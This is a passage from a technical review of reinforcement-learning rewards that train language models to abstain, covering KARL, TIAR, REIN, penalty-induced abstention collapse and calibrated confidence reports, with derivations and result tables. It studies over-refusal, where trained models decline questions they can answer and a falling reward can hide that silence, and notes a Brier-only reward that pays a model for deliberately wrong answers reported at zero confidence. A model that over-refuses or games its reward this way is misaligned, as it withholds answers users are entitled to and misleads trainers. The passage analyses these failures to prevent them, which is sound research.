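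To explain it, they sampled eight replies per question from both models before training. They then looked only at groups with at least one abstention and at least one other kind of reply, because only these could teach the model about abstaining. Most of these groups contained wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. In such a group, abstaining gets a positive advantage under any reward that scores it higher than a wrong answer, so early training mainly pushes the model towards abstaining.

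That push is appropriate on the questions that produce it, since the model had no right answer to offer. It does harm when the behaviour spreads to other questions, which depend on the same weights. KARL's reward gives the same advantages as the ternary reward in these groups, so switching to it does not remove the push.

Gao and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. In the first half of the steps, half of the questions get a binary reward and the other half get KARL's reward. Under the binary reward, the model learns nothing from a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, which weakens the pressure to abstain. The questions with KARL's reward keep the model abstaining some of the time. In the second half, KARL's reward applies to every question and trains the model to abstain where it still answers wrongly.

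### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The table gives the percentages of right / wrong answers. The rest are abstentions. The training did not use TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) or ARC-Challenge.

| Model and method | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompt only | 38.7 / 55.3 | 71.6 / 27.1 | 55.8 / 43.9 | 81.7 / 18.0 |
| Llama, binary | 56.3 / 43.7 | 76.8 / 23.2 | 66.0 / 34.0 | 82.4 / 17.6 |
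| Llama, ternary | 34.9 / 11.5 | 61.4 / 6.3 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 71.9 / 10.0 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 | 67.9 / 8.6 | 57.7 / 9.5 | 80.0 / 10.9 |
| Qwen, prompt only | 23.0 / 44.5 | 49.7 / 33.3 | 43.2 / 35.0 | 88.0 / 11.1 |
| Qwen, binary | 37.0 / 63.0 | 64.2 / 35.8 | 60.7 / 39.3 | 87.6 / 12.4 |
| Qwen, ternary | 11.9 / 5.1 | 39.2 / 8.6 | 25.2 / 7.0 | 83.6 / 8.2 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3 / 24.2 | 51.7 / 17.4 | 43.0 / 21.8 | 87.2 / 10.5 |

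On NaturalQuestions, KARL raised Llama's right answers by 4.0 percentage points and cut its wrong answers by 38.6 points, a relative drop of 70%. Qwen's right answers rose by 3.3 points and its wrong answers fell by 20.3. On the unfamiliar sets, right answers rose or fell by less than 4 points, and wrong answers fell in every case.

Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a score they call Rely. If T, U and F are the shares of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers, then

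Rely = (1 − U)(1 − F) + U × T.

Since the three shares add up to 1, this simplifies to T + U(1 − U). The bonus for abstaining peaks when a model declines half of the questions. Past that point, replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" lowers the score. Rely is therefore a poor way to judge a cautious model, such as the ternary Qwen, which declined to answer 83% of NaturalQuestions.

KARL still mostly leads on a fairer measure, right answers minus wrong answers, which is the quantity that the ternary reward trains for. KARL beats the ternary reward in seven of the eight comparisons, by 1 to 13 points. The exception is Qwen on NaturalQuestions, where KARL scores 2.1 and the ternary reward 6.8. A model that simply followed a stricter threshold for answering would have fewer right answers but a better score on this measure. The ternary runs usually scored worse, which supports the idea that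 something went wrong in their training.

Gao and colleagues got the ternary results by rerunning TruthRL's reward, and their run behaved differently from the original. In *TruthRL*, the same Llama model without retrieval got 43.8% of NaturalQuestions right and 30.9% wrong, with almost no loss of right answers compared with prompting. Wei and colleagues also found that abstentions became rarer during training in groups that contained a right answer, so their model was not learning to abstain on everything. They trained on 656 questions from CRAG, according to *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), while the rerun used 19,200 questions from a different source. Whether a ternary reward leads to the trap seems to depend on the data and the length of training.

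KARL did little harm to reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, Llama's share of correct answers rose from 83.7% to 86.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 64.3% to 62.5% under KARL and to 53.4% under the ternary reward. Qwen's share rose slightly on both sets under KARL.

### How far the boundary moved

The binary runs suggest how quickly labels can go out of date. Llama's accuracy on NaturalQuestions rose from 38.7% to 56.3% after one pass through the training questions, which did not include the test questions. Llama therefore answered at least 17.6% of the test questions correctly only after training. It had abstained on 6.0% before training, so answering questions it had previously declined explains at most about a third of that gain. Labels based on one answer per question before training would have marked all the newly correct questions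 as unknown.

Labels based on a rule such as "any of 256" would have lagged less. Reinforcement learning often makes a model reliably give answers that it previously gave only occasionally, and such a rule would have counted many of those questions as known from the start. The lag is worst for labels meant to capture what a model usually gets right, and those labels matter most for deciding whether to answer or abstain.

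The binary results also give a rough estimate of over-refusal, as with TruthRL. KARL's Llama model declined to answer 40.6% of NaturalQuestions and got 13.6 percentage points fewer right than the binary model. If both models had the same knowledge, about a third of KARL's abstentions were over-refusals, compared with 40% for the ternary reward and 56% for a model that abstained at random. For Qwen, the shares are 22% for KARL, 30% for the ternary reward and 37% for random abstention. These estimates are probably too high, because binary training may have improved the model's recall more than KARL did. Even so, KARL still seems to leave a good deal of over-refusal, although it re-estimates the knowledge boundary at every training step.

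### Changing the mix

Gao and colleagues varied the share of questions that got the binary reward in the first stage. These are Llama's percentages on NaturalQuestions.

| Binary share in first stage | Right | Wrong | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (KARL's reward throughout) | 36.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 |
| 25% | 42.4 | 22.1 | 35.5 |
| 50% | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |
| 75% | 39.3 | 13.7 | 47.0 |
| 100% | 55.5 | 44.5 | 0.0 |

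With no binary questions, the model got 36.0% right, almost the same as under the ternary reward. This is as expected from the table of advantages, since the two rewards treat groups without a right answer identically. Most of KARL's gain in right answers on this test set therefore comes from the two-stage schedule. The reward itself seems to matter more on BioASQ, where KARL's reward alone gave 52.7% right answers, against 39.0% for the ternary reward.

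When the first stage used only binary questions, the model stopped abstaining altogether and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. The BARREL runs without worked examples had the same problem.

The results between these extremes are harder to explain. A larger binary share should make the model less inclined to abstain, yet it abstained more at 75% than at 25%. Gao and colleagues do not explain this. The differences may be partly noise. The 75% and 50% mixes score almost the same on right answers minus wrong ones, at 25.6 and 26.0.

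The length of the first stage had a more regular effect. When the first stage lasted for all of training, Llama got 50.6% right and 31.4% wrong. Switching to the second stage halfway gave 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, which is 14.7 points fewer wrong answers but also 7.9 points fewer right ones. That tradeoff is reasonable for many uses, but it doesn't fit the paper's claim that the second stage leaves accuracy intact.

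The choice of training questions mattered even more. KARL worked as well when trained on questions that the untrained model got right about 10% of the time as it did on the standard mix. After training on questions that the untrained model got right about 90% of the time, the model abstained on only 0.5% of the test set and got 51.0% wrong. Nearly every group in that training run contained a right answer, so the model almost never earned a reward for abstaining.

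Gao and colleagues list this dependence on hard questions among KARL's limitations. They also point out that the model learns nothing from a group of replies that all score the same, and that a reward with only three outcomes does not suit long answers, which can be partly right. The switch between stages follows a fixed schedule, and they suggest timing it by the model's progress instead.

### When silence confirms itself

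KARL's estimate has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. The rule treats a group with no right answer the same way whether the model doesn't know the answer or knows it but mostly says "I don't know". What follows is a deduction from the reward, and no experiment has tested it directly.

Take one question, and let a be the chance that the model attempts an answer and q the chance that an attempted answer is right. Each reply is then right with probability aq. Consider one reply in a group of G. The chance that none of the other G − 1 replies is right is

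s = (1 − aq)^(G−1).

If the reply is an abstention, it scores +1 with probability s and −1 otherwise, which averages 2s − 1. If it is an answer, it scores +1 with probability q and −1 otherwise, whatever the other replies are, which averages 2q − 1. Answering therefore earns more when

q > (1 − aq)^(G−1).

The condition includes the answer rate a, so the answer threshold depends on how often the model already answers. In a group of eight, a model that always answers should keep answering if it is right more than about 20% of the time. For a model that answers only 5% of the time, the threshold is about 76%.

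Suppose a model is right on 60% of its attempts at some question. If it always answers, the other seven replies in the group almost certainly include a right one, so an abstention earns about −1.00 on average, compared with +0.20 for an answer. If it answers only 5% of the time, the other seven contain no right answer 81% of the time, so an abstention earns +0.62, while an answer still earns +0.20. The model knows just as much in both cases, but in the second the reward trains it to abstain. Each further abstention makes a right answer in the next group less likely, so the estimate becomes more likely to treat the question as beyond the model's knowledge.

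This calculation uses raw rewards and ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which softens the effect. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that when answers are rare, this division moves the threshold of a penalty-based reward to 50%, whatever the penalty. The same happens with KARL's reward. If a group contains a single answer, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 when it is right and −2.65 when it is wrong, so its average advantage is zero when it has a 50% chance of being right. Averaging the advantages over all possible groups of eight gives the right-hand column below.

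| How often the model answers | Threshold from raw rewards | Threshold with GRPO's normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always | 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 31% | 26% |
| 20% | 49% | 37% |
| 5% | 76% | 46% |
| Almost never | near 100% | near 50% |

With normalisation, the reward favours answering the question that the model gets right 60% of the time, however often the model attempts it. For a question with a 40% success rate, the reward favours answering if the model attempts it at least 20% of the time, but abstaining if the model attempts it only 5% of the time. The ternary reward's normalised threshold stays at 50% at every attempt rate, because that reward treats right and wrong answers symmetrically.

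The run that used KARL's reward throughout offers a partial check. Llama's abstention rate on NaturalQuestions rose from 6% to 50%, and it ended with 20 points fewer right answers than the binary model. Abstention that reinforces itself could produce this result. But the ternary reward, whose threshold doesn't depend on the answer rate, led to 53.6% abstention, so the run can't show whether the rise came from this feedback or from the early push towards abstaining that both rewards share. The result is consistent with the right-hand column, where KARL's threshold is always below the ternary one but approaches it as the model abstains more often.

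The derivation also suggests why the first stage helps. A model trained only with the mixed reward abstains on 18% of the test questions, so it would start the second stage answering often on most questions, and the threshold is lowest when the model answers often.

Larger groups should help too, since more replies are more likely to include a right answer. For a model that always answers, the raw threshold falls from 32% with four replies to 20% with eight and 13% with sixteen. When Gao and colleagues increased the group size from four replies to eight, Llama's abstentions fell from 56.8% to 40.6%. They attribute the higher rate to false "unknown" labels from small samples. Increasing the group size to sixteen made no real further difference.

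*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in models that search for information before answering. When "I don't know" earned an extra reward of 0.5 whenever no reply in the group was right, the model began to decline hard questions instead of working on them. BAPO therefore suspends this reward early in training and whenever the replies to a question still vary widely. Without these controls, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 35.2% of questions instead of 16.8%, and its accuracy was 37.8% instead of 44.8%. This is a second case of the "any right reply" test encouraging too much abstention, though again there could be several causes.

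### Counting only the attempts

One way to break the feedback is to leave abstentions out of the estimate. Pan and colleagues do this in TIAR. They calculate the share of right answers among the attempts,

p̂ = right / (right + wrong),

and propose 1 − 2p̂ as the ideal score for abstaining. That is +1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. If a model becomes quieter without becoming less accurate, p̂ gets noisier but does not fall on average.

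Putting this score straight into the reward reduces the advantage of a rare right answer, because a higher score for abstaining on a hard question raises the group's average. In a test by Pan and colleagues, this version lowered average accuracy by 0.76 points compared with the plain ternary reward. TIAR therefore calculates the usual ternary advantages first, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantages of the abstentions only.

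In the group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, p̂ is 1/6. TIAR raises each abstention's advantage from +0.71 to +1.37, while KARL sets it at −0.38. KARL discourages abstaining here because the one right answer suggests that the model could learn to answer reliably, whereas TIAR encourages it because the five wrong ones suggest that the model should not be answering yet. The better approach depends on whether further training can make the right answer more common.

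TIAR's measured benefit is small. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was better than the ternary reward at identifying questions that call for abstention on 17 of 31 test sets, and had higher accuracy on 11 of 24. These counts are close to chance, and each result comes from a single training run. Many of the test questions were also unanswerable for anyone, because they were ambiguous or rested on a false premise, so they barely test what a particular model knows.

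### REIN: a boundary relative to the current model

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, use the same test as KARL with sixteen replies. They call the result "policy-relative", meaning it describes what the model currently produces under the chosen sampling settings. It does not establish whether the knowledge is missing from the weights.

They also calculate an upper limit on the chance of a correct reply when every reply in a group fails. With 95% confidence, the limit is 17% after sixteen failures and 31% after eight, the group size in KARL. This chance also depends on how willing the model is to answer. A model that answers only 5% of the time, but is always right when it does, would still give no correct replies in 44% of groups of sixteen.

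REIN trains a model to write out its reasoning, then a short reflection on whether its draft answer is reliable, and then either a final answer or "I don't know". One part of the reward depends on whether the model judged its draft correctly in the reflection. Another part gives +1 for abstaining if no final answer in the group is right and −1 if at least one is. A wrong final answer scores 0 on this part, which is higher than the score for an unnecessary abstention. Right answers earn separate points.

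Huang and colleagues trained only on GSM8K. They first fine-tuned the model on the format, then ran GRPO with a prompt that offered "I don't know" as an option, and later removed that option from the prompt. This table shows what each part contributed for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, in percentages.

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with rewards for accuracy and format | 84.6 | 15.2 | 0.2 |
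| With the reflection reward | 85.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| With the abstention reward | 84.3 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| With both | 85.0 | 8.8 | 6.2 |

The abstention reward removed about 6 points of wrong answers and cost at most 0.3 points of right ones. The pattern held on three sets that the model had not trained on: MATH, ARC-Challenge and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. Averaged over all four sets, adding the abstention reward to the reflection reward cut wrong answers from 27.8% to 18.9% and right ones from 72.2% to 71.5%. (Huang and colleagues also report gains for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, but its untrained scores are identical to Llama-3.1-8B's in every column, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error.)

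This is a much better trade-off than KARL made on NaturalQuestions, where roughly a third of Llama's abstentions may have replaced right answers. But the tasks are very different, because a model that works through a maths problem can detect that its attempt has failed, while one that recalls a date in a few words has less evidence that its answer is wrong. The untrained Qwen model also got 79.1% of GSM8K right, so most groups of sixteen would have contained a right answer from the start. Under the derivation above, training is then unlikely to make such a model abstain too often.

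Huang and colleagues checked REIN's abstentions against 64 further samples per question. On GSM8K, 82.6% of the abstentions were on questions that none of the samples got right, and the model declined 71.3% of all such questions. On MATH, the figures were 78.4% and 65.7%. The remaining abstentions were not necessarily over-refusals, because one right answer in 64 tries is weak evidence of knowledge. But if the samples came from the trained model, any abstentions among them would count as failures, making its refusals look better justified than they were.

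When Huang and colleagues increased the group size from four replies to sixteen, the share of GSM8K questions the model answered fell from 95.8% to 93.8%, the opposite of the effect in KARL. Abstentions were rare at the start of this training, and a larger group is more likely to contain one for GRPO to reinforce. This may have outweighed the effect of the lower threshold.

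## When penalising errors silences questions the model can answer

Training with a plain penalty for wrong answers can also lead a model to decline every question, including those it nearly always gets right. This can happen even though the answer threshold under such a penalty doesn't depend on how often the model answers. Che and colleagues prove that this collapse is possible, and they produced it in two language models. Their remedy is to make the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and to let it abstain only once it is in use.

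### How the pressure to abstain spreads

Take one question, and again let a be the chance that the model attempts an answer and q the chance that an attempted answer is right. With a penalty of L for a wrong answer, an attempt earns on average

m = q − L(1 − q).

The average reward on the question is a × m. Training changes a through its log-odds, v = log(a/(1 − a)), and the slope of the reward with respect to v is

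a(1 − a) × m.

The sign of m follows the answer threshold, so the slope favours answering exactly when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The slope's size also depends on a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. A model that almost never answers therefore gets very little feedback on whether it should.

Trainers often add a KL penalty, which takes away points as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.) One would expect this penalty to pull a model that has stopped answering back towards its old behaviour. But Che and colleagues point out that the slope of the KL term is a(1 − a) × (v − v₀), where v₀ is the starting value of v. If the penalty has weight β, the two slopes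 combine to

a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

Both terms contain a(1 − a), so as answers become rare, the pull back towards answering fades along with the push away from it.

Suppose, for example, that one shared v controls how often the model answers any question. Four-fifths of the questions are hard, and the model gets those right 25% of the time. The rest are easy, and it gets those right 95% of the time. With L = 4.5, the answer threshold is 82%. The average reward for an attempt is about −3.1 on a hard question, +0.7 on an easy one, and −2.4 over the whole set. The model starts by answering 95% of the time, and β is 0.01.

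| Answer rate | a(1 − a) | Push towards abstaining | KL pull towards answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0024 | 0.0001 |

The pull is never more than about 4% of the push in this table, and the two would balance only at an answer rate of about 10⁻¹⁰¹. A penalty on changes to the model's weights would keep its pull as answers become rare. Che and colleagues show that it would stop the fall at a low but stable answer rate. The reverse form of KL, which swaps the roles of the two models, would also stop the fall because it grows without limit as answering disappears. The usual form penalises total silence very little. In this example, never answering adds 0.03 points of KL penalty and avoids more than two points of penalty for wrong answers.

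The collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering everything loses points on average, which means that the model's average accuracy is below the answer threshold.
- The model decides whether to answer different questions through shared parameters, using a signal that can vary only within limits, such as a score between 0 and 1.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

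In the simplified models that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. If each question in the example had its own v, v would settle about 72 units above its starting value for the easy questions and more than 300 below it for the hard ones, so the model would answer exactly the questions it should. When all the questions share one v, the hard questions outweigh the easy ones and lower v for both.

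A real model can learn to tell the two kinds of question apart and then resume answering the easy ones. But the slope for learning this distinction also contains the factor a(1 − a), so learning becomes extremely slow once answers are rare. The theory predicts that the answer rate will stay near zero for a long time, possibly recovering long after most training runs would have ended.

The average reward rises towards zero as the model goes silent, so a trainer who watches only the reward could easily mistake silence for success. In the example, always answering earns about −2.4 per question, never answering earns 0, and answering only the easy questions earns about +0.15. Going silent therefore achieves 94% of the possible improvement. The trainer could detect the problem by also measuring coverage on the questions the model can answer.

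### The penalty that GRPO applies when answers are rare

None of this depends on GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which causes a separate problem. When a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, L cancels out of the advantages, so right and wrong answers get advantages of equal size and opposite sign. GRPO then encourages answering whenever q is above 1/2. Che and colleagues describe this as an effective penalty of 1, because setting L = 1 gives an answer threshold of 1/2.

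With L = 4.5, the designed rule is to abstain on any question that the model gets right less than 82% of the time. When answers are rare, however, GRPO encourages answering questions that the model gets right between 50% and 82% of the time. When answers are common and groups are large, GRPO discourages answering these questions, as intended. The answer rate settles where the two effects cancel. For a question that the model gets right 70% of the time, averaging over all possible groups of eight puts this point at an answer rate of roughly 70%, whereas the designed rule is to always abstain. The balance point falls roughly in proportion to 1/G as the group size G grows. A trainer who raises the penalty to make a model more careful may therefore get much less caution than intended on these questions.

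Che and colleagues tested this by keeping the language model fixed and training only four numbers that turn one of its internal signals into a decision to answer. At low answer rates, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 produced the same change in behaviour, as predicted. They recommend leaving out the division. Some trainers discard groups in which every reply scores the same and sample new ones, but they prove that this doesn't help, because the expected change per sampled reply stays the same.

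### Silence within ten steps

For their main experiment, Che and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short trivia questions. To meet the first condition, they chose four-fifths of the questions from those the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and the rest from those it got right at least 90% of the time. The penalty was 4.5. They used an algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation could not have caused a collapse. Each reply had to begin with a marker for either answering or refusing, and a refusal ended the reply. The markers let them read the chance of answering directly from the model's probabilities.

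For 500 easy questions that were not in the training data, the median chance of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002.

The model could still produce the right answers. At several points in training, the researchers made it answer each of the 500 questions 256 times, and on average it was right 94% to 97% of the time. Depending on the run, accuracy on 432 to 461 of the questions stayed above the 82% threshold at every check, even at the lower end of the margin of error. Refusals on these questions were over-refusals in the strictest sense, since the model could answer them correctly and the scoring rule favoured answering.

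In a control run, Che and colleagues repeated the training with the same random choices but removed the reward signal from the hard questions, while keeping the KL penalty on them. The median chance of answering the 500 easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check, so the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones in the main runs. At the end of the main runs, they measured the reward's slope at exactly zero and the KL penalty's at less than a billionth, compared with a reward slope of 108 in the control.

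One run with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 ended differently, with a late and partial recovery. When offered the option to abstain, this model answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, even before training. Its median chance of answering collapsed by step 10, stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and finished at 1.0. The mean finished at only 0.65 because the model still abstained on a substantial minority of the questions. In the matching control run, the model was answering nearly everything soon after step 10. The late recovery fits the prediction of a long plateau, but a single run can't show how long such plateaus usually last.

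These experiments were designed to produce a collapse, using a harsh penalty, a mix of mostly hard questions, and abstention reduced to a choice between two markers. The theory does not fully cover an ordinary language model, in which the same weights produce both the decision to answer and the answer. The experiments show that the collapse can still happen in such a model, though Che and colleagues did not test refusals written in free text.

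### A harsh penalty on school maths

A smaller experiment fills part of that gap. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school-level problems from GSM8K. The model could reason first but had to end with a number or "I don't know". Before training, it was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. A penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34, sets the answer threshold equal to that accuracy. They trained with penalties above and below this value for 100 steps, without dividing by the standard deviation, then tested the model on 500 other problems.

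| Penalty, compared with 2.34 | Answer threshold | Runs | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter (0.59) | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 times (1.9) | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 1.25 times (2.9) | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| Four times (9.4) | 90% | 2 | at least 99% in both |

Before training, the model abstained on 2% of problems. After training at four times the threshold value, it declined even the problems it had previously solved in all eight attempts. A few of those refusals may have been justified, since a model with an 85% success rate on a problem has about a one-in-four chance of solving it in all eight attempts. But the model's success rate on many of those problems must have been above the 90% threshold.

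Average accuracy predicted nearly all of these outcomes. When it was above the threshold, the model kept answering even most of the individual problems on which abstaining would have earned a higher reward. When it was far below the threshold, the model stopped answering the easy problems too. We would expect this if the decision whether to answer is largely shared across problems.

The run at 1.25 times the threshold value seems to be an exception, because the model's starting accuracy of 70.1% was below the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile. Bottman and Oblomkov's explanation is that training made the model better at maths before it learned to stop answering. Its accuracy when it answered passed 75% within 40 steps, while it was still answering most problems. At four times the threshold value, accuracy reached 77% to 80%, well short of the required 90%, and the model stopped answering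 between steps 40 and 80. A trainer can therefore estimate the risk in advance by comparing the model's accuracy on the training questions with the answer threshold. A small shortfall may disappear as the model improves, but a large one probably won't.

### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues had suggested stating the threshold in each question so that one model could adapt to several levels of risk. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way, using GRPO on maths problems. They drew a new threshold t between 0 and 1 each time, stated it in the prompt and deducted t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. They tested the model on problems from AIME, an American maths competition.

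The model's rates of refusals and wrong answers hardly changed with the stated threshold, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise from training on so many different thresholds at once. GRPO's normalisation may also have contributed. If they used the usual division by each group's standard deviation, the model could have learned how much the penalty mattered only from groups that contained right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. They describe these runs as preliminary and show only the first 60 steps, so longer training might have improved the results.

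### Why TruthRL's models kept answering

TruthRL penalised wrong answers, but the trained model did not abstain on every question. Che and colleagues offer two reasons. TruthRL's penalty was already 1, so replacing it with an effective penalty of 1 changed nothing. They also consider it plausible that its training questions did not meet the first condition, because retrieved documents can raise accuracy above the 50% threshold.

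The second reason is less convincing for TruthRL's runs without retrieval. The untrained Llama model gave more wrong answers than right ones on the test questions there, so answering everything would have lost points. Accuracy on the training questions may have been different, or the model may have learned to tell which questions it could answer before its answers became rare. The three conditions make a collapse possible but don't guarantee one in a full-sized language model. Gao and colleagues found an abstention trap with the same reward, and their result fits the theory better because their Llama model also began with more wrong answers than right ones, on questions similar to those it trained on.

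Whether a penalty pushes a model towards silence depends on the model as well as the questions. Che and colleagues note that at least 33 models on the first AA-Omniscience leaderboard scored zero or below. They take this as a sign that training with L = 1 on such questions would at first have pushed these models towards silence. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the newer questions right and about 12% wrong, so it would score above zero at any penalty up to about 6.6.

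### Answer every question, and abstain only in use

The remedy removes the third condition by giving the model no option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and states a probability c that its answer is right. When people use the model, a simple program compares c with a threshold they choose and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if c is too low. A hospital and a pub quiz could then use the same model with different thresholds. Trainers could also measure over-refusal directly, because they would have an answer to grade for every question the program declined.

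The usual way to train the report is the Brier score, which charges the squared difference between c and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that reports 80% loses 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is q, its average loss is

(c − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when c = q. The slope with respect to c is 2(c − q), which contains no factor that vanishes when answers are rare. (If the model writes its confidence as words, the chance of writing a particular number can still become very small, but models usually start out overconfident, so this is unlikely to trap them at zero.)

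A Brier score alone has a serious flaw in its second term, q(1 − q). An honest report removes the first term, but the model still loses the second, which is largest at q = 0.5. A model that is right 30% of the time can therefore improve its score by becoming worse at the task and reporting its lower confidence honestly. The table gives the average score for honest reports with different extra rewards for a right answer, when each question starts at 1 point.

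| Chance of being right | Brier score only | Plus 1 for a right answer | Plus 2 for a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 70% | 0.79 | 1.49 | 2.19 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can get the highest possible score by always giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. Adding 1 for a right answer fixes this, but improving from a 0% to a 10% chance of being right, with confidence reported accurately, then raises the expected reward by only 0.01. Che and colleagues therefore recommend adding more than 1 for a right answer, and they used 2.

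Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already proposed the version with 1 point, which they call RLCR, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They prove that the average reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and reports its true chance of being right. This does not hold for every scoring rule that rewards honest reports. For example, if the model reports a chance c of being right, the logarithmic score gives a penalty of −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. With 1 point added for a right answer, an honest model averages about −0.23 on answers that have a 10% chance of being right, but scores 0 on answers that are certain to be wrong.

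Wu and colleagues derived the same reward as RLCR from the ternary reward. They set the score for abstaining to 2t − 1, between +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which makes t the threshold for answering. They then imagined a program that answers whenever the model's confidence c is at least t, and averaged its score over every threshold from 0 to 1. The average is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which equals the correctness reward minus the Brier loss. Training on this reward is therefore like training on all the ternary rewards at once, except that the model always answers and the program decides when to abstain.

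### How informative the trained reports are

In their own test of the remedy, Che and colleagues used the same mix of questions and the same algorithm that had led to silence. Neither model collapsed, which confirmed the main prediction. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions above the 82% threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model finished with 98% of questions above the threshold and 94% accuracy.

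These runs are weaker evidence on whether the reports can separate right answers from wrong ones. The smaller model's final Brier loss was 0.22. If its accuracy of 69% covers the same questions, a program that reported 69% every time would have had a loss of 0.21. For the larger model, the corresponding losses were 0.052 and about 0.055. The reports also came from a small trained component that read the model's internal state after the question, so they were closer to a probe's output than to a confidence stated in words.

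Damani and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence. They gave Qwen2.5-7B questions from HotpotQA with some of the useful paragraphs removed, so it often lacked the information it needed. The table compares their method, RLCR, with a reward for right answers only. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. AUC here measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

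| Measure | HotpotQA, right answers only | HotpotQA, RLCR | Six other test sets, right answers only | Six other test sets, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Brier loss | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's stated confidence far better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. Much of the gain on HotpotQA, though, came from matching average confidence to average accuracy. A program that reported 62% for every answer would have had a calibration error of zero and a Brier loss of about 0.24, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. That program would be useless for choosing which questions to decline, and RLCR's AUC of 0.69 is only a moderate improvement on it. On the other test sets, the calibration error was still large at 0.21, and Damani and colleagues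 found that the model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers to one question.

A separate model, trained to judge the answers of the model that had learned from right answers only, did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an AUC of 0.66, but its AUC fell to 0.58 on the other sets. Part of RLCR's benefit came from the model writing out an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Without that analysis, the calibration error on HotpotQA rose to 0.09, and replies were less than half as long.

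The reports were more informative on hard maths. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. They then tested the same model, with no further training, on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. GPT-5 had no special training for this task and stated its confidence when asked.

| Test and model | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error |
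|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME, Qwen trained on right answers only | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| BeyondAIME, Qwen trained with confidence reports | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| BeyondAIME, GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen before training | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen trained with confidence reports | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.10 |

The paper's main result is that the small model gained more from abstaining than GPT-5 did. Averaged over all thresholds, abstaining raised the small model's ratio of right to wrong answers by a factor of 2.2, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 started from a much higher ratio and still gave about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one, compared with 1.4 for the best-known variant of the small model. A user who wanted reliable answers would therefore still have been better off with GPT-5, even though the small model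 was better at recognising its own mistakes.

Wu and colleagues also describe calibration as a skill that transfers from maths to facts. After maths training, the model's confidence ranked its answers better on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, but stayed far too high. With a threshold of 50%, the model chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of the questions. Always abstaining would have been right on 94%, because the model knew so few of the answers. At that threshold, the model would have answered at least 40% of all the questions wrongly.

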